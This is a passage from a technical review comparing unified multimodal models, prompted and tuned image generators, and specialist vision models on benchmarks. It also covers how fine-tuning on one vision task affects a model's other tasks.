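For icons written as drawing code, joint training raised the score for writing an icon's code from 80.64 to 81.70 and the score for turning code into an icon from 80.21 to 86.52. For three-dimensional scenes, adding tasks such as drawing the view after a camera movement raised the average score on nine understanding benchmarks from 57.15 to 59.01.

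### Mutual help or a one-way benefit

*UnifiedVisual* (2025) argues that learning to understand images and learning to generate them strengthen each other. Its experiments hold the data for one ability at 120,000 samples and increase the data for the other from zero to the same amount. Adding generation data raises understanding scores, and adding understanding data raises generation scores. The understanding scores come from POPE, a benchmark of simple questions about objects, so they provide little evidence about harder questions.

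The opposing view is that understanding helps drawing but drawing does little for understanding. *UMM-JEPA* (2026) draws this conclusion from earlier controlled studies, but adds that gains from drawing depend on the task. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, from a Meta-led team, provides some of the most direct evidence. The team trained models on 50 billion tokens of one kind of data and added up to 200 billion tokens of another. Adding understanding data markedly improved drawing, while adding drawing data left understanding and language roughly unchanged, with small fluctuations but no trend. The same pattern appeared with raw pixels and with separate encoders for reading and drawing.

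The team also tested whether single concepts transfer between understanding and drawing, using computer-generated scenes of simple objects. They removed a concept, such as yellow or "behind and to the right", from the drawing data but kept it in the understanding data, or the reverse. A model that had only answered questions about yellow objects could not draw them, and one that had only drawn them could not answer questions about them. Understanding did help with drawing spatial relations, sizes and numbers of objects. Drawing helped understanding only with counting, and only slightly.

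However, when the team fine-tuned the models on the missing colour or shape for 2,000 steps, those already trained to draw it learned to answer questions about it faster than those never trained on it. Their accuracy, averaged over fine-tuning, was 13 to 27 points higher. Earlier training in answering questions gave almost no head start in drawing a new colour.

These findings are more compatible than their opposing conclusions suggest. On general question answering, the gain from drawing is about one point in Wu and colleagues' shared design and close to zero in the Meta-led study. The gains are larger on geometry and spatial tasks, where answers depend on exact positions that a model must also get right to draw the picture. Both studies used small models, and the Meta-led team ran each experiment with a single random seed, so differences of a point could be chance.

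A model may also be unable to state in text the facts it learned by generating images. *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026) cites work on "modal aphasia", in which a model fine-tuned to reproduce something accurately as an image still cannot reliably recall it in text.

### Drawing while answering

A unified model could also draw a sketch to help it answer a question. Zhu, Kan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?*, using 100 puzzles of each of six kinds, including mazes and sliding blocks. In one method, the model first redraws the puzzle with a grid and coordinates, then reasons in text.

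Zhu and colleagues found that open unified models did better on some easy puzzles when they made their own drawings, but did not test this on harder puzzles. To separate making a drawing from using one, they also supplied correct drawings for easy, medium and hard puzzles. With the supplied grid, Qwen3.5-9B, a vision-language model that cannot draw, found the best route through 90% of easy mazes, compared with 25% using text reasoning alone. Its score with the grid fell to 33% on medium mazes and 6% on hard ones. Most open unified models stayed near zero even with correct drawings, so their main weakness here was in reading drawings rather than making them.

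A unified model has a clearer advantage when a task requires both understanding and generation. Wu and colleagues compared a single model that interprets an indirect editing request and then draws the result with a pair of models that split the work. All three models started from the same weights and were trained on the same examples. The single model scored higher than the pair on two benchmarks (18.88 against 16.66 and 68.33 against 66.48), but lower on edits that needed logical reasoning (9.41 against 11.76).

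### Prompting generators to perceive

Unified-IO produced depth maps and segmentations as coloured images, which software can decode. A general image generator might be able to do the same from a prompt alone.

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, tried this with Google's video generator Veo 3. They gave it a picture as the first frame and a written instruction, with no further training. They tested it on 62 kinds of task, from finding edges to solving mazes, and it succeeded at least sometimes on many that its developers had not trained it for. Within ten attempts, Veo 3 solved 78% of small mazes, while Veo 2, released about half a year earlier, solved 14%.

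On edge detection, Veo 3 scored 0.77, against 0.90 for a specialist model. On segmentation, the average overlap between its output and the true objects was 0.74 on 50 easy pictures, each with one to three large objects. Both scores use the best of ten attempts, which a user couldn't pick out without knowing the right answer, so they are an upper limit on what a user could expect. Asking for a green background instead of white raised the segmentation score from 0.66 to 0.74, perhaps because green screens are common in video.

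Di, Wang and Xie (2026) ran a broader test in *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?*, with one attempt per picture and 500 pictures per benchmark. The segmentation scores below are average overlaps in percent. The depth score is the average error in percent, and the counting score is the average error in number of objects.

| Task | Nano Banana 2 (Google) | Qwen-Image-Edit (Alibaba) | Best specialist system |
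|---|---|---|---|
| Segmenting a described object (RefCOCO) | 70.4 | 30.9 | 79.4 |
| Segmenting from an indirect question (ReasonSeg) | 70.3 | 25.2 | 62.5 |
| Segmenting manga drawings | 55.4 | 13.0 | 18.0 |
| Depth in indoor photographs (lower is better) | 12.8 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Counting (lower is better) | 7.3 | no valid output | 16.7 |

The specialist models were still better on familiar photographs, while Google's image generator did better on drawings and on questions that need reasoning. At counting, it beat the specialist model but not Gemini 3.5 Flash, which just writes the number and was off by 4.4 on average.

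Unified models did worst. BAGEL and two similar models returned the original picture with a filter-like change, however the prompt was worded. Combining reading and drawing in one network was therefore not enough to make it draw what it had read.

A prompted generator's score depends heavily on the test. Alibaba's generator had a depth error of 5.6% in Di and colleagues' test, but Liu, Lin and Chen (2026), in *Open-Source Image Editing Models Are Zero-Shot Vision Learners*, measured 17.6% for the same version on the same indoor dataset, with a different prompt and different processing. Di and colleagues also found that none of their generators could reliably estimate surface normals, while Liu and colleagues measured an average error of 17.7 degrees for FireRed-Image-Edit, about as good as a generator tuned for the task. Liu and colleagues tried 48 ways of matching colours to directions on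 five pictures and kept the best, whereas Di and colleagues required one fixed convention. Some generators may therefore capture the geometry but not follow the colour code.

Zero-shot claims are also hard to verify. Alibaba disclosed that the training data for its image editor include depth estimation, which probably explains the editor's strong depth score. Di and colleagues could not check the closed generators for similar training, because their makers have not disclosed the data.

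### Tuning generators to perceive

If colour codes are the obstacle, a little training on them should help. Gabeur, Long and colleagues tested this at Google in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026) by mixing a small share of perception examples into Nano Banana Pro's original training data. They call the resulting model Vision Banana.

Each task needs a colour code that software can reverse. For depth, Vision Banana converts a distance of d metres into a number between 0 and 1:

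position = 1 − (1 + d/10)⁻²

This number gives a position on a path along the edges of the colour cube, from black to white. An object at 1 metre has position 0.17, one at 10 metres 0.75 and one at 11 metres 0.77. The first metre takes up about 7.5 times as much of the path as the eleventh, so the code is most precise close to the camera. To decode a pixel, the software finds the nearest point on the path and inverts the formula.

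Vision Banana scored 69.9 on Cityscapes, a segmentation benchmark of street scenes, against 65.2 for the specialist SAM 3. Neither had trained on that dataset. Trained only on computer-generated depth data, Vision Banana placed 92.9% of pixels within the usual tolerance on four depth datasets, against 91.8% for Depth Anything 3. On nuScenes, a driving dataset, it reached only 64.3%, against 84.0% for the specialist UniK3D. In human comparisons with the original generator, people preferred Vision Banana's pictures 53.5% of the time and its edits 47.8% of the time, so the tuning did little or no harm to image generation.

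Gabeur and colleagues conclude that training on image generation gives a model general visual understanding, much as predicting text does for language. Results from the base model, Nano Banana Pro, support part of this claim. It scored 70.2 on ReasonSeg when Di and colleagues prompted it without tuning. Vision Banana scored 79.3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro rewriting the questions. But Google has not released the base model or its data, so outsiders cannot tell how much perception training it had already received.

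Jadon and colleagues repeated the experiment with public data and FLUX.2 Klein, an open generator. Tuning raised the 4-billion-parameter version's score on ReasonSeg with rewritten questions from 24.1 to 67.9, so most of its ability to produce usable masks came from tuning. The tuning ran for 100,000 steps on 2.1 million examples, much more than the small adjustment Google describes, although the open generator is probably much smaller than Google's.

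Jadon and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter version reached 73.9 on Cityscapes, above Vision Banana, but only by segmenting each picture 20 times with different colours and taking a vote. A single attempt averaged 65.6. Most errors came from finding a region but painting it the wrong colour, since the single-attempt score rose to 85.9 when the researchers gave each region its correct label. In a smaller experiment, a model trained with one fixed colour per class dropped from 53.9 to 7.1 when the prompt assigned new colours. Training with random colours prevented this.

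Tuning also lowered the automatic score for how well new pictures match their prompts, from 0.791 to 0.741 for the smaller model and from 0.812 to 0.782 for the larger one, while most editing scores held up. *ReVision* (2026) avoids this drop by keeping the generator frozen and computing a small, temporary set of weight changes for each picture and instruction.

### Commercial systems

Google and OpenAI both let people discuss a picture, request changes and receive a new one in the same conversation, though this does not prove that a single model handles every step. In March 2025, OpenAI said that GPT-4o's image generation was built into the model and produced pictures autoregressively, piece by piece, as it does text, whereas its earlier DALL-E had used diffusion. Google markets its Nano Banana generators as Gemini image models but has not published the size or training data of Nano Banana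 Pro.

Google's own research sometimes splits the work between models. Gabeur and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to check whether an object was present before Vision Banana marked it. With Veo, a language model rewrites the user's prompt before the video model receives it. Wiedemer and colleagues suspect that this language model, rather than the video generator, solved the Sudoku puzzles in their test.

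## 2024 to 2026: general models against specialists, and the cost of fine-tuning

Specialist models, each trained for one task, output boxes, masks or a distance for every pixel, while most general models answer in text. To compare them on equal terms, researchers have to turn the specialist's task into questions that a chat model can answer. Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* for seven general models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The specialists won on every task. By September 2026, the strongest general model had overtaken specialists on two of the same tasks, detection and segmentation.

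### Turning a vision task into questions

GPT-4o was poor at writing coordinates. When asked directly for boxes around objects in COCO photographs, it had an average precision of 17.7, counting a box as correct if its overlap with the true box exceeded 0.5. But the models tested were fairly good at recognising what a picture shows, so the researchers split each task into many small recognition questions, a method called prompt chaining.

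- **Detection.** The model first lists the objects in the photograph. For each object, the software cuts the picture into a grid of three by three cells and asks whether each cell contains any part of it. It discards the empty cells and repeats the process on what remains, until the crop fits the object.
- **Segmentation.** An algorithm that knows nothing about objects groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour and texture into small regions. The model names the class of each region, and every pixel in the region gets that class. For each region, the model sees a close crop, a wider crop and the whole picture. With the regions only marked on the full picture, GPT-4o's average overlap on 100 images fell from 41.7% to 25.8%.
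- **Grouping.** Starting from one marked point, the model decides which neighbouring regions belong to the same object, and the software adds them until none are left to add.
- **Depth.** The model sees pairs of regions and says which is farther away. The software then looks for one number per region that fits all the answers.
- **Surface normals.** The method is the same as for depth, but the model says which region faces more to the right, upwards or forwards.

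For depth, the software chooses a value x for each region to minimise the sum of (x_far − x_near − 1)² over all pairs, plus a term that keeps neighbouring regions similar. Suppose the model's answers place a wall farther away than a table, the table farther than a cup, and the wall farther than the cup. Without the extra term, the best values are 0 for the cup, 0.67 for the table and 1.33 for the wall. The software then scales and shifts these values to fit the true distances. If those are 1, 2 and 3 metres, the fit is exact. If the wall is instead 6 metres away, the fit gives 0.5, 3 and 5.5 metres, even though the model ordered every pair correctly.

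### GPT-4o against the specialists

Ramachandran and colleagues added three controls, because even correct answers can give a poor result. They put the specialist's output through the same chain, so that it lost precision in the same way. They calculated the score of a chain in which every answer was correct. They also gave GPT-4o a blank image to measure how well it could score by guessing.

The table reports GPT-4o's detection scores as average precision over a range of overlap thresholds, and its segmentation and grouping scores as average overlap in percent. Depth and normals scores are rank correlations, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation to the true ordering.

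| Task | GPT-4o | Specialist | Specialist in the chain | Perfect answers in the chain | Blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 31.9 | 80.2 (Co-DETR) | 51.5 | 50.1 | below 0.01 |
| Segmentation | 44.9 | 65.5 (OneFormer) | 60.6 | 83.4 | 0.03 |
| Grouping | 59.1 | 80.9 (SAM 2) | 72.4 | 81.8 | not tested |
| Depth | 0.54 | 0.95 (Omnidata) | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Normals, left to right | −0.14 | 0.80 (Omnidata) | 0.64 | 0.64 | −0.48 |

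The controls matter most for detection. GPT-4o trailed Co-DETR by 48 points, but more than half of that gap disappeared when Co-DETR had to use the same grid. The remaining gap came about equally from choosing the wrong grid cells and from errors in the list of objects. At the looser overlap threshold of 0.5, GPT-4o scored 60.6. Choosing the right cells for every object it listed would have raised the score to 75.4, and a correct list as well would have raised it to 92.2.

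The chain more than tripled GPT-4o's score at the looser threshold but lowered the scores of models that could already write coordinates. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 31.3 when asked directly for boxes to 18.1 with the chain, and Alibaba's Qwen2-VL fell from 24.4 to 15.3. The published ranking of general models on detection is therefore unreliable, although none of them came close to Co-DETR with either method.

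Part of the specialists' lead probably came from prior exposure to COCO, on which Co-DETR was the leading model. The team also tested 4M-21, a vision model trained on many tasks, without training it on the benchmark. It scored 47.7 on its own and 30.7 in the chain, slightly below GPT-4o.

GPT-4o was much better at recognising objects than at judging their geometry. It scored 77.2% on ImageNet classification, against 90.9% for the best specialist model. When estimating surface normals, it often confused surfaces facing left with surfaces facing right, which explains the negative correlation between its predictions and the true left-right directions. It also tended to treat whatever was higher in the picture as farther away, even in a blank image.

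OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, did better than GPT-4o on geometry. On the full test, o4-mini scored 0.58 on depth and 0.22 on left-to-right normals, though it scored lower than GPT-4o on detection, segmentation and grouping. The larger models o1 and o3 also did better on geometry, but they were tested on only the ten images where GPT-4o had done worst. Almost any other model would look better than GPT-4o on images chosen this way, so the o4-mini result is better evidence.

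### BLINK: easy for people

Prompt chains take many requests per image. Multiple-choice questions that people can answer at a glance test perception with fewer requests. *BLINK* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,807 such questions across 14 tasks. Some ask which of two marked points is closer to the camera or which is darker. Others ask which of four points in a second photograph matches a point in the first, or which of two boxes fits an object better. People answered 95.7% correctly. GPT-4V, the best model at the time, got 51.3%, and guessing would get 38.1%.

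BLINK's questions are hard to answer from a description. Fu and colleagues had GPT-4V write a detailed caption of each picture, including the marked points, and gave only the caption to a text-only version of GPT-4. On MMBench, a general benchmark, the text-only model scored 5.7 points higher than GPT-4V with the pictures. On BLINK it did no better than guessing. High BLINK scores are therefore better evidence of visual perception than high scores on benchmarks that models can partly answer from captions alone.

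Fu and colleagues also ran specialist models on six of the tasks.

| Task | Guessing | GPT-4V (2024) | Specialist | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching points across views of a scene | 25.0 | 33.7 | 96.5 | 99.6 |
| Which point is closer | 50.0 | 59.7 | 97.6 | 99.6 |
| Direction of camera movement | 50.0 | 55.6 | 90.2 | 92.1 |
| Matching parts of similar objects | 25.0 | 28.8 | 71.2 | 94.6 |
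| Spotting the real photograph | 25.0 | 34.1 | 68.9 | 100.0 |
| Which surface is darker | 33.3 | 38.8 | 77.6 | 99.6 |

The specialists nearly matched people on the first three tasks, which have well-studied geometric solutions, but scored 22 to 31 points lower than people on the others. No available model, general or specialist, was good enough for those remaining tasks.

General models have improved a great deal since. *Visual Perception on Blink 41 (val)*, a page on the benchmark-tracking site Wizwand, lists January 2026 scores of 87.4 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 69.1 for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B and 66.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5. These figures are second-hand, and newer models have replaced all three. If they are right, the best general model was within about 8 points of people by then. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, also scored slightly higher than GPT-5, so a stronger general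 model doesn't always perceive better.

One remaining weakness was comparing more than two distances. In HardBLINK, a harder version of the depth task, models must pick the closest of three, four or five marked points, so guessing gets between 20% and 33%. In *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (2026), GPT-5 Mini scored 52.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 55.7. Their scores rose to 81.5 and 77.7 when they also received a specialist tool's output, rewritten as text cues. Much of the difficulty was therefore in extracting the distances from the picture rather than using them. This also suggests that letting a general model consult a specialist is a practical alternative to choosing between them.

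### General models in late 2026

*Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (September 2026) compares six leading general models with people and specialist models on a wide range of vision tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 10.7 points higher than the specialist on object detection and 4.3 points higher on segmentation. On grounding, it scored 93.1, close to human performance. All six models beat the specialist at finding a described object in a three-dimensional scene. On three-dimensional object detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.3, close to the specialist.

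Results were less consistent on visual and spatial reasoning, where the six models differed more widely. On specialised images, such as chest X-rays and satellite photographs, several general models approached or exceeded the specialists. Fourteen months earlier, Ramachandran and colleagues had found that general models trailed specialists on every task they tested, but that conclusion no longer holds for the strongest models.

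However, a general model that beats one specialist does not necessarily beat the others. GroundAnything, a grounding model with 4 billion parameters, scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra across 30 grounding benchmarks. In Di and colleagues' comparison, specialists also produced sharper and more accurate depth maps than image generators did.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads Roboflow's *Vision Evals* (2026) and ranked first on counting, reading text and reasoning. In November 2026 it averaged 89.4% over five tasks, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon at 87.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 86.5%. The best model with downloadable weights, Qwen3.8 27B, averaged 69.5% over four of the tasks. Roboflow sells computer vision tools and chose the tasks itself. The ranking includes no specialists, so it is more useful for comparing general models with each other than with specialists.

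### Training a general model on the specialists' tasks

Developers can also include the specialists' tasks in a general model's training, as Florence-2 did in 2023. *Youtu-VL* (2026) does this without adding task heads. For segmentation, its language model computes word probabilities for each piece of the image and labels the piece with the most likely class name. It estimates depth the same way, using names for distance ranges instead of class names. It writes bounding boxes as ordinary text.

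Youtu-VL reached an average overlap of 54.2% on ADE20K, a segmentation benchmark of varied scenes, compared with 47.8% for GiT, an earlier model built around vision tasks.

SenseNova-Vision, from *Vision as Unified Multimodal Generation* (2026), treats vision tasks as generation. It scored higher than Youtu-VL on COCO detection, with an average precision of 53.7 against 47.1. The two were almost equal on street-scene segmentation, at 71.2% and 70.4%.

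Florence-2 had scored 43.4 on COCO detection, so general models trained for this task gained about ten points in under three years. But UNINEXT, which was built on a specialised detector, had already reached 60.6 by 2023. SenseNova-Vision also scored well below Google's Vision Banana at segmenting an object from an indirect question (63.2 against 79.3), though Vision Banana used Gemini to help with those questions.

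### What fine-tuning on one task does to the others

Most organisations cannot train a general model on every task they need, so they fine-tune an existing one. Some developers release models for this purpose, such as Google's PaliGemma (2024). It connects a SigLIP vision encoder to Gemma, a small language model, and has about 3 billion parameters. Its paper's title includes the phrase "for transfer", meaning that users should fine-tune the model on their own task before relying on it.

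Li, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *Generalizing Vision-Language Models to Novel Domains* that fine-tuning on too few examples can disturb the links a model like CLIP has learned between images and text, and so lower its scores. Fine-tuning on one task can also change how well a model does on tasks it isn't being trained on. *12-in-1* had instead measured how tasks affect one another when a network learns them together.

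In *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models* (2025), Sachdeva, Uppal and colleagues measured this side effect at Microsoft Research India. They used Qwen2.5-VL with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters and 13 of BLINK's 14 tasks, leaving out the puzzles taken from IQ tests because they had no training set. For each task, they fine-tuned a copy of each size of the model on that task alone, using training examples from the dataset BLINK had drawn on, and tested it on all 13 tasks. They ran this with four random seeds, producing 156 fine-tuned models.

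#### Measuring the change

A gain of two points means more when a model is already close to the best possible score. The researchers therefore measure the share of the remaining gap that fine-tuning closes, which they call the Perfection Gap Factor:

score = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (ceiling − accuracy before)

With a ceiling of 95, going from 90 to 93 gains 3 of the 5 remaining points and scores 3/5 = 0.60. Going from 40 to 50 gains 10 of the 55 remaining points and scores only 10/55 = 0.18, although the gain in points is more than three times as large. A drop in accuracy gives a negative score.

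In a third example, accuracy falls from 98 to 97 with a ceiling of 99. The paper gives the score as −0.50, but the formula gives −1/1 = −1.00. A score of −0.50 would be correct for a ceiling of 100, which the experiments use for every task. With that ceiling, the first two examples score 0.30 and 0.17, so the choice of ceiling changes the gap between their scores.

The measure caps gains at 1 but puts almost no limit on losses. On a task with 200 questions, a model that falls from 99.5% to zero scores −199. The same change in accuracy also counts for more when the starting accuracy is higher. BLINK's validation set has about 140 questions per task, so one more correct answer adds 0.7 points, which scores 0.02 for a model that starts at 60% and 0.14 for one that starts at 95%. Sachdeva and colleagues analyse gains and losses separately for this reason.

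To rate how much one task's training helps the other tasks overall, they combine the size of the gains with the number of tasks that improve:

positive transfer = (1 − e^(−p/N)) × average score of the tasks that improved

Here p is the number of tasks that improved and N is the number tested. If training improves only one of 13 tasks, by 0.6, the result is 0.074 × 0.6 = 0.044. If it improves ten of them by 0.1 each, the result is 0.537 × 0.1 = 0.054. Small gains on many tasks can therefore count for more than one large gain.

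#### Gains, losses and model size

Positive transfer grew with model size, but negative transfer showed no consistent trend. The middle-sized model, with 7 billion parameters, had the sharpest losses. A larger model is thus more likely to improve on other tasks, but it may still get worse on some of them.

In the smallest model, training on art style, counting or spatial reasoning made the other two worse, but in the largest model these tasks belonged to a group of nine in which training on any one improved all the others. The largest such group in the two smaller models had four tasks. The largest model still had four tasks that all made one another worse: spotting the real photograph, judging camera movement, choosing the better box, and matching parts of similar objects.

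Some tasks were consistently good or bad to train on:

- **Matching parts of similar objects** helped other tasks more than average at all three sizes, even though it was one of the four conflicting tasks in the largest model.
- **Matching parts with the same function**, such as the points on two tools that could pull out a nail, did more damage than average. The effect was statistically significant only in the two smaller models.
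- **Judging which point is closer** and **judging which image is more similar** gained the most from training on other tasks.
- **Spotting the real photograph** tended to get worse when the model trained on something else.

Tasks that depend on basic properties of the picture, such as depth, surface darkness and matching points, had the largest positive effects on other tasks on average. They also had the largest negative effects, according to the appendix. The paper's recommendation to train on these tasks because they help is therefore too simple, since it doesn't consider which other abilities matter to the user.

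The findings may not generalise to every use. All 13 tasks are multiple choice, and the training examples use the same format as the tests, so some of the positive transfer could come from learning to answer this kind of question rather than from better perception. A test with a different model, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, gave a broadly similar pattern. Results on questions about videos were less consistent than the paper suggests. The most helpful training task there was judging surface darkness and the most harmful was spotting the real photograph, while on BLINK the most helpful and most harmful were the two tasks that match parts of objects.

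The scores can also help choose training data for a task that has none of its own. Sachdeva and colleagues trained the middle-sized model on a mixture of the tasks that had helped the target task most. This beat random mixtures on several tasks. On two of them, fitting a missing piece into a picture and choosing the better box, it also beat training on the target task itself. They describe the experiment as preliminary.

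### Training order and averaged weights in GeoMELT

Fine-tuning a model on several tasks together can keep it from losing the ability to do some of them, but the result depends on the starting point. Silva, Magalhães and colleagues (2025) found this in *An Efficient and Effective Encoder Model for Vision and Language Tasks* with GeoMELT, a 271-million-parameter model for satellite and aerial photographs. It starts from BEiT-3, the Microsoft model that learns by predicting hidden parts of images and texts. One network handles search, captioning, question answering and grounding. For search, it processes image and text separately and compares their vectors, as CLIP does. For the other tasks, it processes them together and writes its answer, which for grounding is four coordinates between 0 and 100.

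Silva and colleagues first took a version of BEiT-3 that its developers had fine-tuned for image search and trained it on all the tasks together. Search and captioning worked well, but in grounding the predicted boxes overlapped the true ones by only 16% on average. Training for ten more epochs (passes through the data) did not help. A version trained on grounding alone reached 66.2%, so the network was capable of the task.

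Next, they trained the model on grounding and then on all the tasks, which kept grounding at 66.5% but lowered the search scores. Finally, they averaged the grounding model and the search model, weight by weight, and started the joint training from the result. Averaging needs no training, and the search model was already public.

The table shows the results after joint training. The retrieval columns show recall averaged over ranks 1, 5 and 10 and both directions. The captioning column shows CIDEr multiplied by 100 to match the scale of the earlier captioning scores, and grounding is measured by average overlap.

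| Starting weights | Retrieval (RSICD) | Retrieval (RSITMD) | Captioning (RSICD) | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for search | 41.33 | 54.54 | 279.3 | 15.97 |
| Same, ten more epochs | 40.76 | 54.09 | 275.1 | 15.12 |
| Trained for grounding | 35.22 | 47.77 | 267.6 | 66.52 |
| Average of the two | 39.32 | 51.95 | 267.8 | 66.52 |

Averaging recovered about two thirds of the search performance lost on each of these two datasets. Captioning barely recovered on RSICD, but the averaged model did better than the model that started from search on two of the other three captioning datasets. The last two rows have identical grounding scores, which may be a copying error, since two separately trained models would be unlikely to match exactly.

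Search may have suffered mainly because the version trained on grounding first did not start from the weights fine-tuned for search, rather than because it learned to ground. Averaging restored some of the effect of that earlier training, which would explain why search improved so much. The experiment gives clearer evidence that the model needed a period of training on grounding alone before the joint stage to do well at that task.

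The final GeoMELT model did well for its size. Trained on 282,000 examples, it had an average retrieval score of 40.7 on RSICD and 51.6 on RSITMD. GeoRSCLIP, a search model trained on 5 million image-text pairs, scored 38.9 and 51.8. GeoMELT was much weaker at answering questions about low-resolution satellite images, averaging 70.9% against 92.7% for GeoVLM-R1, a version of Qwen2.5-VL fine-tuned for such images. Silva and colleagues suspect that GeoMELT did badly because these images have a much lower resolution than the rest of its training data, and they think it would need more of them in training.

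### When to use each kind of model

General models without fine-tuning are the sensible starting point when the tasks vary or when a task depends on understanding a request. They need no labelled data, and the strongest now match or beat some specialists at detection, segmentation and grounding. They can also reason about what they see. For example, Google's image generator beat a specialist system at segmenting an object from an indirect question. This advice applies to the best closed models. The best open models score about 20 points lower on Roboflow's ranking, so someone who has to run a model on their own computers may get much worse results.

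A specialist is preferable for one fixed task on many images, particularly if the output has to be precise at every pixel. Di and colleagues found that Depth Anything V2-Large, a depth model, processed 828 images a minute on a single Nvidia H800 chip, using 3.5 GB of memory. At that rate, a million images take about 20 hours. Roboflow lists a cost of $0.0061 and a time of 8.7 seconds for the top model in its ranking. If those figures are for one request, a million images would cost about $6,100, and 8.7 seconds per frame would be too slow for a robot or a car.

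**A fine-tuned general model** makes most sense when the images are unusual or the answers must take a particular form, and the user has labelled examples. On VRSBench, which asks for long descriptions of aerial photographs, GPT-4V scored 19.1 on CIDEr without fine-tuning, while the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 scored 33.9 after fine-tuning. Some of that difference may come from learning the style of the reference descriptions, as happened when SimVLM was fine-tuned on COCO captions. The leading general models of 2026 also do much better on satellite images than GPT-4V, which is now old. The case for fine-tuning is stronger for medical images, where Qwen3.5 without fine-tuning placed boxes far less accurately than a model trained for the task.

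A user who fine-tunes a model should keep the original for other tasks. LoRA, which Sachdeva and colleagues used, makes this easy because it leaves the original weights intact. If one fine-tuned model has to handle several tasks, the user needs to test it on all of them. Published results for a related model are a poor substitute, because some tasks that helped each other in the largest Qwen2.5-VL model hurt performance in the smallest.
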